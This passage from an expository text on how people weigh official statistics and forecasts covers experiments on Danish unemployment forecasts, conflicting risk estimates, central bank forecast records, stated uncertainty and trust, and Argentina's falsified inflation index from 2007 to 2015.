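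The sophisticated Danes behaved roughly as the example implies. The opposition's 5% forecast lowered their expectations more than the government's did, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The 7% forecast gives stronger evidence. These voters already expected 7.1% on average, so a 7% forecast from a source they merely distrusted should have left that average unchanged. But the opposition's forecast lowered it by 0.23 points and the government's raised it slightly, and the difference between the two effects was highly significant.

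One explanation is that some sophisticated voters had expected unemployment above 7% and others below it. If good news from the opposition is more believable than bad news, voters who had expected a higher figure would have lowered their estimates by more than the others raised theirs. Voters may also have assumed that the opposition was overstating unemployment even at 7%, and adjusted the figure down. Under either explanation, they must have considered which party would benefit from the figure.

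Among sophisticated voters who put current unemployment between 5% and 7%, for whom a forecast of almost 7% was bad news, the government was more persuasive than the opposition. General trust in the Liberals cannot explain this reversal, even if more people trusted them than the government to begin with.

Unsophisticated voters showed no such pattern. They expected 11.5%, so both forecasts were good news and the opposition should have been more convincing than the government each time. It was slightly less convincing, but the differences were well within sampling error. These voters did give the central bank's 7% forecast more weight than either party's, so they noticed the bank's expertise or independence but apparently not the parties' motives. Alt and colleagues found a broadly similar contrast when they measured sophistication by education, income and interest in politics, though the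 estimates were less precise.

Party loyalty mattered little in Denmark, although trust in American statistical agencies differs by party. Danes who had voted for a governing party did not respond differently to the government's forecasts, and right-wing voters did not respond differently to the opposition's. Alt and colleagues think partisanship has less influence on a subject like unemployment because everyone wants it to be low.

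Voters also need to know what a source's motives are. A government that is planning spending cuts may want a gloomy forecast, and an opposition that recently held office may claim credit for a good one. A voter who assumed the usual motives here would mistake a self-serving report for one that goes against the source's interests.

### From expectations to votes

Ten to twenty minutes after the forecast, and after many unrelated questions, the interviewers asked people how they would vote. Alt and colleagues used the random assignment to isolate the changes in expectations that the forecasts caused. When a forecast lowered the unemployment rate people expected by one percentage point, they became 3.5 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for a governing party. This suggests that people had done more than repeat a number to the interviewer.

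The estimate was 6.1 points for sophisticated voters and 1.6 for the others, and the second was not significantly different from zero. Alt and colleagues conclude that only sophisticated voters act on what they learn about the economy. The published standard errors make this less certain, because the difference between the two estimates is only borderline significant. Unsophisticated voters also revised their expectations much further. The bank's 5% forecast lowered their expectations by 2.4 points. At 1.6 points of support for each point of revision, that would add almost 4 points to the government's support among them, compared with about 5.5 among sophisticated voters.

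### One high figure and one low one

Each Danish voter heard a single forecast, but people often hear figures that disagree, as Argentines did when private estimates of inflation contradicted the official rate. In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) gave conflicting figures on pollution to 646 people they recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina.

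Participants imagined that they had to move to one of two areas where pollution caused disease. In the main part of the experiment, two studies had estimated the risk of a nerve disease in Area A at, for example, 110 and 240 cases per million people. Area B had a single, known risk, which a computer adjusted until the participant found the two areas equally attractive. Someone who gave the two studies equal weight would settle on a risk of 175 per million for Area B.

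| Studies of Area A, in the order shown | Order of the studies in time | People | Average equivalent risk | Weight of the higher study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, then 200 | not given | 65 | 178 | 0.57 |
| 200, then 150 | not given | 20 | 178 | 0.56 |
| 110, then 240 | not given | 58 | 191 | 0.62 |
| 240, then 110 | not given | 29 | 170 | 0.46 |
| 110, then 240 | 240 is later | 94 | 197 | 0.67 |
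| 240, then 110 | 110 is later | 74 | 159 | 0.38 |

When the studies were far apart and the higher one came last, 13 of 58 people took Area A's risk to be 240, the higher study's figure. Viscusi and colleagues see in such answers the same alarm that the public shows after a food scare. But when the higher study came first, only one of 29 people did this, and four settled on the lower figure. Averaged over both orders, the higher study had a weight of about 0.54, and the difference from an equal weight of 0.5 could easily be chance. Participants who knew which study was later were about equally likely to adopt its figure outright whether it was the high one (23 of 94) or the low one (18 of 74). They mostly favoured the newest evidence, which is sensible if later studies tend to be better.

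The results still show some sign of extra concern about high figures. The average response to the closer pair of studies was slightly above 175, whichever study came first. People also judged a risk of terminal lymph cancer to be greater when studies averaging 130 ranged from 125 to 155 than when they ranged from 105 to 135. Viscusi and colleagues describe these effects as modest for the typical person.

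Viscusi (1997) drew a stronger conclusion from a survey on environmental risks. Respondents learned reasonably in many respects, but when sources disagreed about a risk, they gave too much weight to the higher estimate, whether the information came from government or industry. Viscusi called this reaction alarmist and considered it an extreme violation of rationality. In *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999) again found that people gave disproportionate weight to the higher figure, whatever its source and particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers were less prone to this and more likely to take a simple average of the estimates.

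### Climate forecasts from scientists and campaigners

People in the Greensboro experiment knew nothing about Area A except the two studies. *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information* (Cameron 2002, published in a journal in 2005) examined what happens when people already have a prior. The participants were 608 economics students aged 17 to 23. They saw local temperature records, which averaged 63.5°F for 1987–1996, and marked their best guess for the annual average in 2011–2020 on a drawing of a thermometer. They also marked a low and a high guess, with only a 5% chance that the true average would fall outside that range.

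Each student then broke a seal in the booklet and saw two sets of forecasts. "Government scientists" gave a best guess of 65.5°F or 66.5°F, and "environmental groups" gave 66.5°F or 69.5°F. The high and low guesses varied too, and each student got one of sixteen combinations at random. Then the students marked their own guesses again.

Cameron compared three accounts of how people would respond to outside forecasts. A strict Bayesian takes every forecast at its stated precision. Her new best guess is the average of her own and those of the two outside sources, each weighted by its precision, and her new precision is the sum of the three. An alarmist learner overreacts, giving the outside sources weights that exceed 1, singly or together. If her own guess was 64°F and both sources forecast 66°F, she might end at 67°F. Someone averse to ambiguity relies more on her own opinion as the outside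 forecasts move further apart.

The students' revised best guesses fitted a weighted average, with weights of 0.43 on their own prior, 0.29 on the government scientists and 0.29 on the environmental groups. The weights on the two outside sources total much less than 1, so Cameron found no alarmist learning on average. A student who first guessed 66°F, then read 65.5°F from the scientists and 69.5°F from the environmental groups, would revise that guess to about 66.8°F.

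The equal weights for the two sources are less certain. They come from a model without a constant term, a restriction that the data reject. With a constant, the weights were 0.56 for the scientists and 0.32 for the campaigners. The scientists' best guess varied by only one degree, which makes its weight hard to estimate.

Cameron rejects strict Bayesian updating too, because the students moved towards the forecasts without becoming much surer of their guesses. The average gap between their high and low guesses was 5.6 degrees before the forecasts and 5.4 afterwards. Applied to the average ranges, the Bayesian formula would have cut it to less than 3 degrees. The students' remaining uncertainty may have been quite reasonable, because the formula assumes that both sources are fully honest and have separate evidence. If scientists and campaigners rely on the same climate models, adding up their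 precision counts some evidence twice.

Cameron found clear support for aversion to ambiguity, with students giving more weight to their own priors when the outside sources disagreed. In the model, a student's prior has a score of 1, plus 0.27 for each degree of disagreement between the two sources. The prior's weight is its score divided by the total score of the prior and both sources. If the sources together score 2, roughly what the average weights imply, the prior has a weight of 0.33 when they agree. If one source gives 65.5°F and the other 69.5°F, the prior's score rises to 2.07 and its weight to 0.51.

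Disagreement made the students trust their own estimates, whereas in Viscusi's surveys it made people favour the higher figure. Part of the reason may be that the students had just studied ten years of temperatures and had a considered estimate of their own, while few people have any idea how many cases of nerve disease a polluted area produces. Cameron also used a different test of alarmism. Under that test, a person who gave weight to only the higher of two outside forecasts would not count as an alarmist learner if that weight was below 1.

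### Why the higher figure might count for more

It can make sense to act on the higher figure without believing it. A person in Greensboro might have thought 175 was the best estimate for Area A and still preferred a known risk of 185 because she disliked uncertainty. The experiment recorded only which area people would choose, so we cannot tell whether a choice reflected an exaggerated belief or a precaution. Viscusi and colleagues argue that, for a single decision, someone who wants to minimise expected harm should consider only the 175. They add that uncertainty can attract people who are able to learn and change their minds, as a gambler may try an unfamiliar slot machine and leave if it pays badly. But a resident would need new studies, not personal experience, to discover that a risk was 240 in a million.

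In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) consider "better safe than sorry" a poor guide for policy. They asked Americans what they would pay to avoid little-understood hazards in drinking water.

| Average yearly payment to remove the hazard | Thinks it poses a personal risk | Not sure | Thinks it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA, a chemical in plastic bottles | $205 | $174 | $60 |
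| Atrazine, a weedkiller | $229 | $168 | $83 |

If "not sure" meant an even chance of being at risk, the unsure group's payment should fall halfway between those of the other two groups, at about $133 for BPA and $156 for atrazine. The unsure group offered far more than that for BPA but only slightly more for atrazine. The average payments are better evidence of overreaction, because they would match what Americans usually pay for safety only if each hazard killed around 5,000 people a year. However, the survey told respondents about harm to laboratory animals and gave them no probability, so they had little basis for offering less.

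People could also give the higher figure extra weight because of what they think about motives. If a factory owner says 110 and a public laboratory says 240, leaning towards 240 is reasonable. If the factory owner gives the higher figure, he is reporting against his own interest, so that figure again deserves extra weight. Viscusi found that the alarmist reaction did not depend on the source, which counts against the idea that people distrusted one particular source. It doesn't rule out suspicion, since people may think that everyone who reports on pollution tends to play it down. The Greensboro participants had less reason to think about motives, because nobody told them who had done the studies.

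A fairer test would include a source with a reason to exaggerate. Cameron's environmental groups might have had one, and the students gave them no more weight than the scientists. But the groups' best guess was never below the scientists', so students may have been discounting high forecasts rather than the groups themselves. Students who suspected the research team of favouring action on climate change gave the government scientists less weight in some of the estimates. They were right to be wary, because Cameron had chosen the forecasts to suit the experiment.

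Official figures can be slanted upwards as well. Aldy and Viscusi (2014), in *Environmental Risk and Uncertainty*, describe regulators' preference for cautious, high estimates of risk as a form of ambiguity aversion. Someone who knows that an agency chooses high estimates out of caution should adjust them downwards.

In Britain in the 1990s, people had good reason to suspect the government of understating a risk. It had long played down the danger that mad cow disease posed to people, and much of the public thought it was protecting farmers. *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2013) reports that 70% of people in a 1995 poll believed the government was withholding facts. In March 1996 ministers announced an apparent link between the cattle disease and a fatal brain disease in humans. The announcement went against the government's interest, and many people acted on it.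 The share who said they had given up beef products such as sausages and burgers rose from 7% in December to 25% in April. But the announcement did not restore trust, since it also revealed that the earlier reassurances had been wrong. In April, 86% said they were suspicious of what ministers told them.

People who rejected the ministers' figures still had to choose among the scientists'. One scientist estimated in 1996 that between 500 and 500,000 Britons would die. Someone who gave both ends of that range equal weight would have expected about 250,000 deaths. By November 2013 the disease had killed 177 people in Britain. Official precautions may have kept the toll down, and giving up burgers was an easy way to avoid the risk of a fatal illness. But while the ministers' record was a reason to doubt their reassurances, it was not evidence that 500,000 people would die.

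## How good the number is: past accuracy and stated uncertainty

An honest agency can still publish a poor figure. Its survey may be too small, its early returns incomplete or its forecasting model out of date. Even someone who trusts the agency's motives should give such a figure less weight than a good one, and the updating rule determines how much less.

### How much a margin of error should matter

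A margin of error shows how far a figure is likely to be from the truth through chance alone. Precision falls with the square of the margin, so a figure with twice the margin is worth a quarter as many observations. In the first example, the ministry's 2% was worth 180 observations to a woman whose own belief was worth 20, so she gave it a weight of 0.9. If the margin had been twice as wide, the figure would have been worth 45 observations, and she would have given it a weight of 0.69 and ended at 4.5% instead of 2.8%. If it had been three times as wide, the figure would have been worth 20 observations, the same as her own belief, and its weight would have been 0.5.

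None of this is discounting, because the ministry published the margin and the woman used it.

Real margins of error can be large enough to matter. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, give the example of British unemployment in early 2019, which had fallen over the year by an estimated 119,000 people, give or take 96,000. A reader who had guessed that unemployment was unchanged, with about the same uncertainty, should have revised that guess to a fall of about 60,000. News reports often lead with the change, although the estimate of total unemployment is much more precise. The 2017 estimate was 1,484,000, give or take about 5%.

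A margin of error usually covers only sampling error. Agencies also revise their first estimates as late returns arrive, and anyone who uses a first estimate should allow for this. If revisions to the ministry's figure are typically as large as its sampling error, and unrelated to it, the figure is worth 90 observations instead of 180, and its weight falls from 0.90 to 0.82. If the revisions usually go in the same direction, the reader can correct the first estimate for that bias instead of giving it less weight. Revisions may also lead people to suspect the publisher of dishonesty, as those to American jobs figures did in 2025, but random revisions are only a reason to doubt a figure's precision.

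When people can observe an agency's past errors, those errors are a better guide to the accuracy of its figures than a published margin of error, since they include mistakes the agency did not anticipate. Forecasts are well suited to this kind of check because the outcome is eventually known.

### A central bank's record

McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, tested how people use a central bank's forecasting record. They recruited Americans online and showed them twelve quarters of a fictitious central bank's inflation forecasts beside the inflation that followed. Each participant forecast the next quarter's inflation and gave a range around the forecast, then saw the bank's forecast and could revise. Participants earned more money for accurate forecasts, and the score for a forecast halved with each percentage point of error. The bank had no reason to lie, so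 the weight participants gave its forecast should mostly reflect their view of its competence.

In the first set of comparisons, the bank's accuracy was steady over the three years but varied between participants. The last column of the table shows the updating rule's result for someone whose own forecasts miss by 1 percentage point on average.

| Bank's average error (percentage points) | Average weight participants gave its forecast | Weight justified if one's own average error is 1 point |
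|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1.71 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Participants gave the most accurate bank the most weight and the least accurate bank the least, but they distinguished between the banks far less than they should have. The three banks in the middle received almost the same weight, and even the drop from 0.60 to 0.47 was not statistically significant. McMahon and Rholes calculated their own benchmark from the ranges participants gave, and it too changed more with accuracy than the actual weights did. Participants' clearest mistake was giving too little weight to the two most accurate banks.

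McMahon and Rholes suggest that people overrate the precision of their own guesses. In these comparisons, participants who gave wide ranges relied on the bank no more than those who gave narrow ones, but in a larger set of comparisons they relied on it more. The design may also have made the banks seem more alike. Before seeing the steady bank, every participant had forecast with two others, each of which had made large errors in one of its three years. Participants may have concluded that a good record did not guarantee accurate forecasts.

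### When the errors happened

In the larger set of comparisons, with about 500 participants, McMahon and Rholes kept the average error at 0.83 points and varied only when the larger errors occurred. They modelled one history on the Bank of England, whose average error fell from 1.10 points in 2010 to 0.34 in 2012. In another, they reversed the pattern so that the error grew. The last row of the table comes from the first set of comparisons.

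| Bank | Average error, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Steady | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Deteriorating | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| Bad throughout | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.47 |

Participants almost ignored the deteriorating bank. Allowing for sampling error, they gave the improving bank no more weight than the steady one, so a bad recent year reduced a bank's influence much more than a good one increased it.

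To measure this, McMahon and Rholes assumed that the importance of an error fades with time. The latest quarter's error counts for a share λ of a participant's judgement, the one before it for λ(1 − λ), the one before that for λ(1 − λ)², and so on. They estimated λ at 0.245 for the improving bank and 0.622 for the deteriorating one, so the last four quarters accounted for about 67% of the judgement in the first case and 98% in the second. If participants had treated all twelve quarters equally, the share would have been 33%.

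McMahon and Rholes call this recency bias, but relying on the last year was a good strategy in their experiment because they constructed the new forecasts to be about as inaccurate as that year's. Participants could not have known this, but it was a natural guess after errors had grown for three years in a row. Someone with an average error of 1 point should therefore have given the deteriorating bank's forecast a weight of about 0.25. Participants gave it 0.11, which is closer to 0.25 than 0.59 is, the weight implied by treating all twelve quarters equally.

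Recency cannot fully explain the result, however. Participants gave the consistently bad bank about four times as much weight as the deteriorating one, though someone who looked only at the last year would have treated the two alike. Participants may have expected the deteriorating bank to get even worse. They may also have corrected its forecasts for bias, since its recent forecasts had mostly been too low, whereas the consistently bad bank's errors nearly cancelled out. A participant who added a point or two to the deteriorating bank's new forecast could have ended near her original guess, and so appeared to ignore the bank. McMahon and Rholes report that their results hold after allowing for systematic bias. They also found a similar pattern when the bank's past forecasts had been too high, but participants could have corrected those as well.

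A bank with a bad recent record regained some influence over participants when a written statement supported its forecast. It made no difference whether the bank blamed its errors on unforeseeable events or on its own policy, but the gain disappeared if the statement admitted that other forecasters had done better. Participants apparently cared more about how the bank compared with other forecasters than about why it had been wrong.

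Professional investors seem to respond to recent accuracy too. McMahon and Rholes found that British government bond yields moved more after Bank of England announcements when the Bank's recent forecasts had been accurate.

### A single figure or a range

A forecast will probably be wrong, so a central bank could publish a range around it. Rholes and Petersen (2020) tested the effect of this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* Participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy in two runs of 30 periods each. Some saw no projection from the computerised central bank, some saw a single figure for each coming period, and some saw the same figure inside a shaded band. Most participants worked in groups of seven, whose median forecast helped to determine inflation, while the others each had their own economy.

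Rholes and Petersen counted participants as using the projection if their forecasts were within 0.05 percentage points of it. They call this measure credibility, but they did not ask participants whether they trusted the bank. Some forecasts would have been this close by coincidence, as the first column of figures shows.

| Share of forecasts within 0.05 points of the projection | Saw no projection | Saw a single figure | Saw a figure and a range |
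|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, one period ahead | 15% | 41% | 34% |
| Individuals, one period ahead | 11% | 38% | 25% |
| Groups, two periods ahead | 15% | 31% | 23% |
| Individuals, two periods ahead | 11% | 26% | 17% |

For individuals forecasting one period ahead, the single figure raised the share by 27 percentage points, while the figure with a range raised it by only 14, about half as much. Group members had an extra reason to be cautious, because using the projection benefited them only if most of the others used it too. But that cannot be the main explanation, because the range reduced use by more among individuals, whose results did not depend on what anyone else did.

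Adding a range makes a figure less precise, but the best guess is still the figure in the middle. Participants who had no better information would have done well to keep using it. The groups given the range made slightly larger errors and were less sure of their own forecasts. But the measure exaggerates any loss of influence. A participant who moves 80% of the way to the projection may count as not using it, so a fall from 38% to 25% in the share counted as using it does not mean that the average weight given to it fell by a third.

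The related experiment by Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, shows that a figure also has to be relevant to the question. They asked 168 students to forecast inflation and output, measured as the gap from its normal level. Some students saw the central bank's projections of those two quantities. Others saw only its projected interest rates, from which they could in principle work out inflation and output because they knew the equations of the economy. Few in this second group used the interest rates effectively, particularly when the economy was volatile, and they relied on the projections less after the bank had made large errors.

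The bank's errors had no such effect on students who saw direct projections of inflation and output, as long as the bank had assumed that people forecast rationally. When it assumed that people extrapolate from the past, many students adopted its projections but abandoned them after large errors. So past errors do not always reduce the weight people give a forecast. This may be because students could see the random shocks to the economy and realise that some errors were unavoidable. The projections that assumed rational forecasting also helped to steady the students' expectations, which made the economy easier to forecast.

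### Trust in the number and trust in its source

People may trust a figure less without trusting its publisher any less. So even if giving a range halves a projection's influence, admitting uncertainty won't necessarily damage the agency's reputation.

Van der Bles and colleagues measured trust in a number and trust in its source separately. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The text gave a single figure, a figure with a range, or a figure with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19.

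Three more online experiments followed, and one on the BBC News website, where a live article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, in some versions with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. A second study, of 2,309 British adults, used current and forecast deaths. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with no stated uncertainty.

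| Experiment | How the text stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments | Range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| | Sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, BBC readers | Range | Not significant | Not significant |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | Not significant |
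| | Sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | Range | Not significant | Not significant |
| | Sentence | −0.25 | Not significant |

Studies consistently find that giving a range slightly lowers trust in the number, or leaves it unchanged, and has no detectable effect on trust in the people responsible for it. Van der Bles and colleagues consider the small loss of trust in the number reasonable, since readers may not have realised that it was uncertain. The BBC's readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7, so they may have been unusually forgiving. But in an experiment on migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted both the number and the source less from the start, and a range did not reduce their trust any more than other people's.

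A vague sentence about uncertainty is riskier. It lowered trust in the number in both studies by Kerr and colleagues, and trust in the source in one of them. A reader told only that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" cannot tell whether the agency is off by 1% or 50%, and may wonder why it does not say. More specific warnings may do less harm. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that an estimate of British national income was likely to be revised did not affect trust in its source.

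The evidence does not show that people correctly adjust how much weight they give a figure when its margin of error changes. Van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, and varied the strength of the verbal warnings. A figure with twice the margin deserves a quarter of the weight, but the width of the range did not affect how uncertain people thought the number was, and it had only small and irregular effects on trust. Most readers probably did not know whether a margin of 71,000 unemployed people was large or small.

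None of these experiments measured both trust in the agency and how much weight people gave its figure. Rholes and Petersen observed how participants used the bank's projection but did not ask what they thought of the bank itself. Van der Bles and Kerr and their colleagues asked about trust but did not measure how far people revised a belief. The most natural reading of the two sets of results is that participants who moved away from the projection would have trusted the bank as much as before, but this is an inference.

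Kerr and colleagues also cite a less reassuring study, in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists in general. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research by Johnson in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An average effect of zero on trust in the source could therefore hide two groups that react in opposite ways.

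### Do people doubt the figures or their use?

The British public seems to doubt the figures much less than the people who quote them. NatCen's *Public Confidence in Official Statistics*, the report on the 2023 survey of trust in the ONS, gives these results for respondents who expressed a view:

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Official statistics are accurate | 83% |
| ONS statistics are free from political interference | 72% |
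| The government presents official statistics honestly | 32% |
| Newspapers present official statistics honestly | 25% |

People who frequently used ONS statistics were more likely than non-users to call official statistics accurate (91% compared with 80%). But they were no more likely to think that the government or newspapers presented them honestly. Using the figures apparently improves people's opinion of the figures, but not of how they are presented.

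Among the minority who distrust ONS statistics, however, 24% said their most important reason was that the government has a vested interest in the results or manipulates them, and 23% said it was that statistics alone do not tell the whole story. People who gave the first reason are accusing the government of interfering with the figures themselves, or at least of wanting to, so honest presentation would not be enough to satisfy them. When respondents could give up to three reasons, 41% chose this one, making it the third most common. Rodgers instead lists misrepresentation by the media (38%) third, which makes the complaints seem more about how the statistics are used than they were.

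Rodgers also analysed written answers about what might increase people's trust in official statistics. People wanted an end to skewed presentation, more detail about methods and more openness about limitations. Statisticians have good reasons to provide that detail and openness, but doing so may not increase trust. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust in either the number or its source. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the British regulator, responded to Rodgers in *Statistics for the public good*. It accepts that existing research does not definitively show how far people trust official statistics, and warns that distrust of politicians and other intermediaries could spread to the figures.

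When NatCen carried out its survey between October and December 2023, the public's high opinion of the figures' accuracy was already somewhat out of date. Problems at the ONS had emerged that year, and the Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, was becoming unreliable. According to the UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026), a committee of MPs described a toxic culture at the agency's senior levels around that time and criticised its overseers for failing to act. Respondents who thought all ONS statistics were equally accurate were giving the unemployment rate too much weight.

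In September 2026, the CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* reported the views of 18 experts on British economic policy. About three-fifths had high confidence in the ONS's consumer price statistics, while half had low or very low confidence in its labour market statistics. The panel is small, but the ONS produces both sets of statistics, so general distrust of the agency cannot explain the large difference in confidence.

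## Argentina, 2007–2015: learning from a falsified inflation rate

From early 2007 until December 2015, the government of Argentina published a falsified inflation rate that was on average about 10 percentage points below unofficial estimates. Argentines had good reason to distrust the official rate. They could ignore it, or they could correct it for the suspected distortion and continue to learn from it. Cavallo and colleagues tried to find out which they did.

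### The takeover of the statistics institute

Inflation in Argentina reached 12.3% in 2005. During 2006 the government imposed price controls, organised boycotts of some retailers and pressed the staff of INDEC, the national statistics institute, to change their methods. Officials wanted to know which shops the price collectors visited. They also asked the staff to reduce the weight given to goods whose prices rose quickly, and to use controlled prices even for goods that shops didn't have in stock.

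In early 2007 the government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute. It fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index (CPI), and replaced her with an assistant to the secretary of commerce. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC employees told the public what had happened, so people soon began to suspect the new figures.

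Other organisations began to publish rival indices. Bevacqua led a think tank that collected prices in Buenos Aires using INDEC's old method, and several provinces continued to publish their own figures. PriceStats, an American company co-founded by Alberto Cavallo, used prices from large retailers' websites. In March 2011 the government fined some private consultants 500,000 pesos. Two months later, opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, began to publish an average of private estimates. In September the government threatened to prosecute consultants who continued to publish their own estimates.

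Cavallo had a commercial interest in one of these indices, but the others gave similar results with different data and methods. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, also checked whether online supermarket prices were a good guide to inflation in other countries. From October 2007 to March 2011, annual inflation in Chile averaged 3.0% online and 3.2% in the comparable official data. In Argentina it averaged 20.1% online and 8.4% officially. Over the whole period, Argentine prices more than doubled online but rose only 35% according to INDEC. He found a similar gap at a different supermarket, and even among only those goods whose prices the government had controlled.

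### What households and investors expected

Torcuato Di Tella University started a national household survey of inflation expectations in August 2006, a few months before the takeover. During 2007, official annual inflation stayed below 9.7%, but expectations reached 30% by the end of the year. In the following years, expectations stayed much closer to the unofficial indices than to the official one. Households could not have copied the PriceStats index in 2007, because it was first published in March 2008, but newspapers were already reporting other unofficial estimates.

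Investors seem to have corrected the official rate too. The government had borrowed about $50 billion in bonds whose payments rose with the CPI. If the official rate is 10 points too low, an investor who wants 5% a year above true inflation has to demand 15% above the official rate. In a comment published with the paper by Cavallo and colleagues, Stefan Nagel shows that the yield on these bonds above official inflation rose from about 5% in 2007 to nearly 15% in 2008. Investors may also have become more worried that the government would default, but the increase matches the distortion well.

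Household expectations show that people did not take the official rate at face value, but they don't show whether people ignored it or corrected it. The official rate was far too low, but it rose and fell at much the same times as the online rate, so a household that added 10 points to it would have expected roughly the same inflation as one that read only the unofficial indices. To tell the two responses apart, researchers had to change the official figure while keeping everything else the same.

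### Learning about inflation and the distortion together

Cavallo and colleagues first worked out what a Bayesian would do. In their model, a person has a belief about inflation and a belief about the bias, meaning the number of points that the government adds to the true figure. The bias is −10 if the official rate is 10 points too low. She learns about both from two sources:

new belief about inflation = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂) × old belief + ω₁ × unofficial rate + ω₂ × (official rate − suspected bias)

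new belief about bias = (1 − ψ₁ − ψ₂) × old belief + ψ₁ × (official rate − old belief about inflation) + ψ₂ × (official rate − unofficial rate)

The weights ω₁, ω₂, ψ₁ and ψ₂ depend on how precise she thinks each source and each of her own beliefs is. She corrects for a bias of −10 percentage points by adding 10, so she reads an official rate of 10% as 20%.

Suppose a woman in Buenos Aires believes that inflation is 28% and that the government understates it by 10 points. She therefore expects an official rate of 18%, but hears that it is 10%. The 8-point surprise could mean that inflation is lower than she thought, that the government is lying more than she thought, or that INDEC's underlying measurement was too low. If she is equally unsure about all three, she attributes a third of the surprise to each. She now believes that inflation is 25.3% and that the government understates it by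 12.7 points.

If she had instead heard 20% from an equally accurate unofficial source, with no distortion to consider, she would have moved halfway from 28% to 20%, ending at 24%. She reacts slightly less to the official 10% because she isn't sure that 10 points is the right correction. If she hears both figures, she ends at 23.2% and estimates the distortion at 11.6 points.

The model also shows how people could have discovered the distortion. Suppose a man initially believes that INDEC's figures are unbiased and that inflation is 20%. An unofficial index also puts inflation at 20%, but INDEC reports 10%. If he is equally unsure about his two beliefs and the two sources, he lowers his estimate of inflation to 18% and begins to suspect that INDEC understates it by 4 points. If he thought the unofficial index was unreliable, he would become suspicious more slowly.

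A large bias does no more damage than a small one in this model, as long as people know that the government always adds or subtracts the same number. Cavallo and colleagues point out that people would learn less from the official rate if they were unsure how the government was altering it. If the government published random numbers, a Bayesian would ignore them.

### Six messages about inflation

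In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues added an experiment to an online opinion survey of Argentine adults. A control group of 750 people received no information. The other 2,388 each read one sentence saying that annual inflation was approximately 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either "one of the official indicators published by INDEC" or an unofficial indicator from consulting firms, analysts and research centres. The researchers chose the source and the figure at random. Everyone then estimated inflation over the previous 12 months, said how confident they were in that estimate, and forecast inflation for the next 12 months.

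| Inflation rate in the message | Average estimate if the source was official | Average estimate if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| No message (control group) | 28.3% | 28.3% |

The forecasts for the next 12 months followed the same pattern. People who had heard an official rate of 10%, for example, expected inflation of 28.2%, and those who had heard 30% expected 39.2%.

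At each of the three rates, people who heard it from INDEC thought inflation was higher than people who heard the same rate from an unofficial source did. The gap was 2.2 points at 10%, 4.7 at 20% and 7.3 at 30%. There would have been no gap if people had taken the official rate at face value.

The three groups that received official figures gave average estimates ranging from 28.6% to 42.1%, so people did not ignore the figures. If they had, the groups' estimates would have been the same.

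The most direct evidence for de-biasing comes from comparing official messages with unofficial ones that gave a rate 10 points higher. On average, people who heard an official 10% gave estimates only 0.3 points below those who heard an unofficial 20%. People who heard an official 20% were 1.2 points below those who heard an unofficial 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People therefore read an official figure as if the true one were about 10 points higher, although one sentence in the paper gives this correction the wrong sign.

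### Why the official 10% seemed to have no effect

A simpler experiment might have compared people told only the official CPI rate, then about 10%, with a control group. The first group would have estimated inflation at 28.6% and the control group at 28.3%. The researcher would have calculated a weight of about zero on the official rate and concluded that Argentines ignored it.

People did not ignore INDEC, because their inflation estimates rose with the official figure they were told. Those told that the official rate was 20% gave estimates 5 percentage points higher than those told it was 10%, and those told it was 30% gave estimates another 8.5 points higher.

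Cavallo and colleagues suggest that the official 10% left the average unchanged because people expected to see it. The official rate had been close to 10% for years, so most people had presumably taken it into account before the survey began. An unofficial rate of 20%, which was also familiar, left the average almost unchanged.

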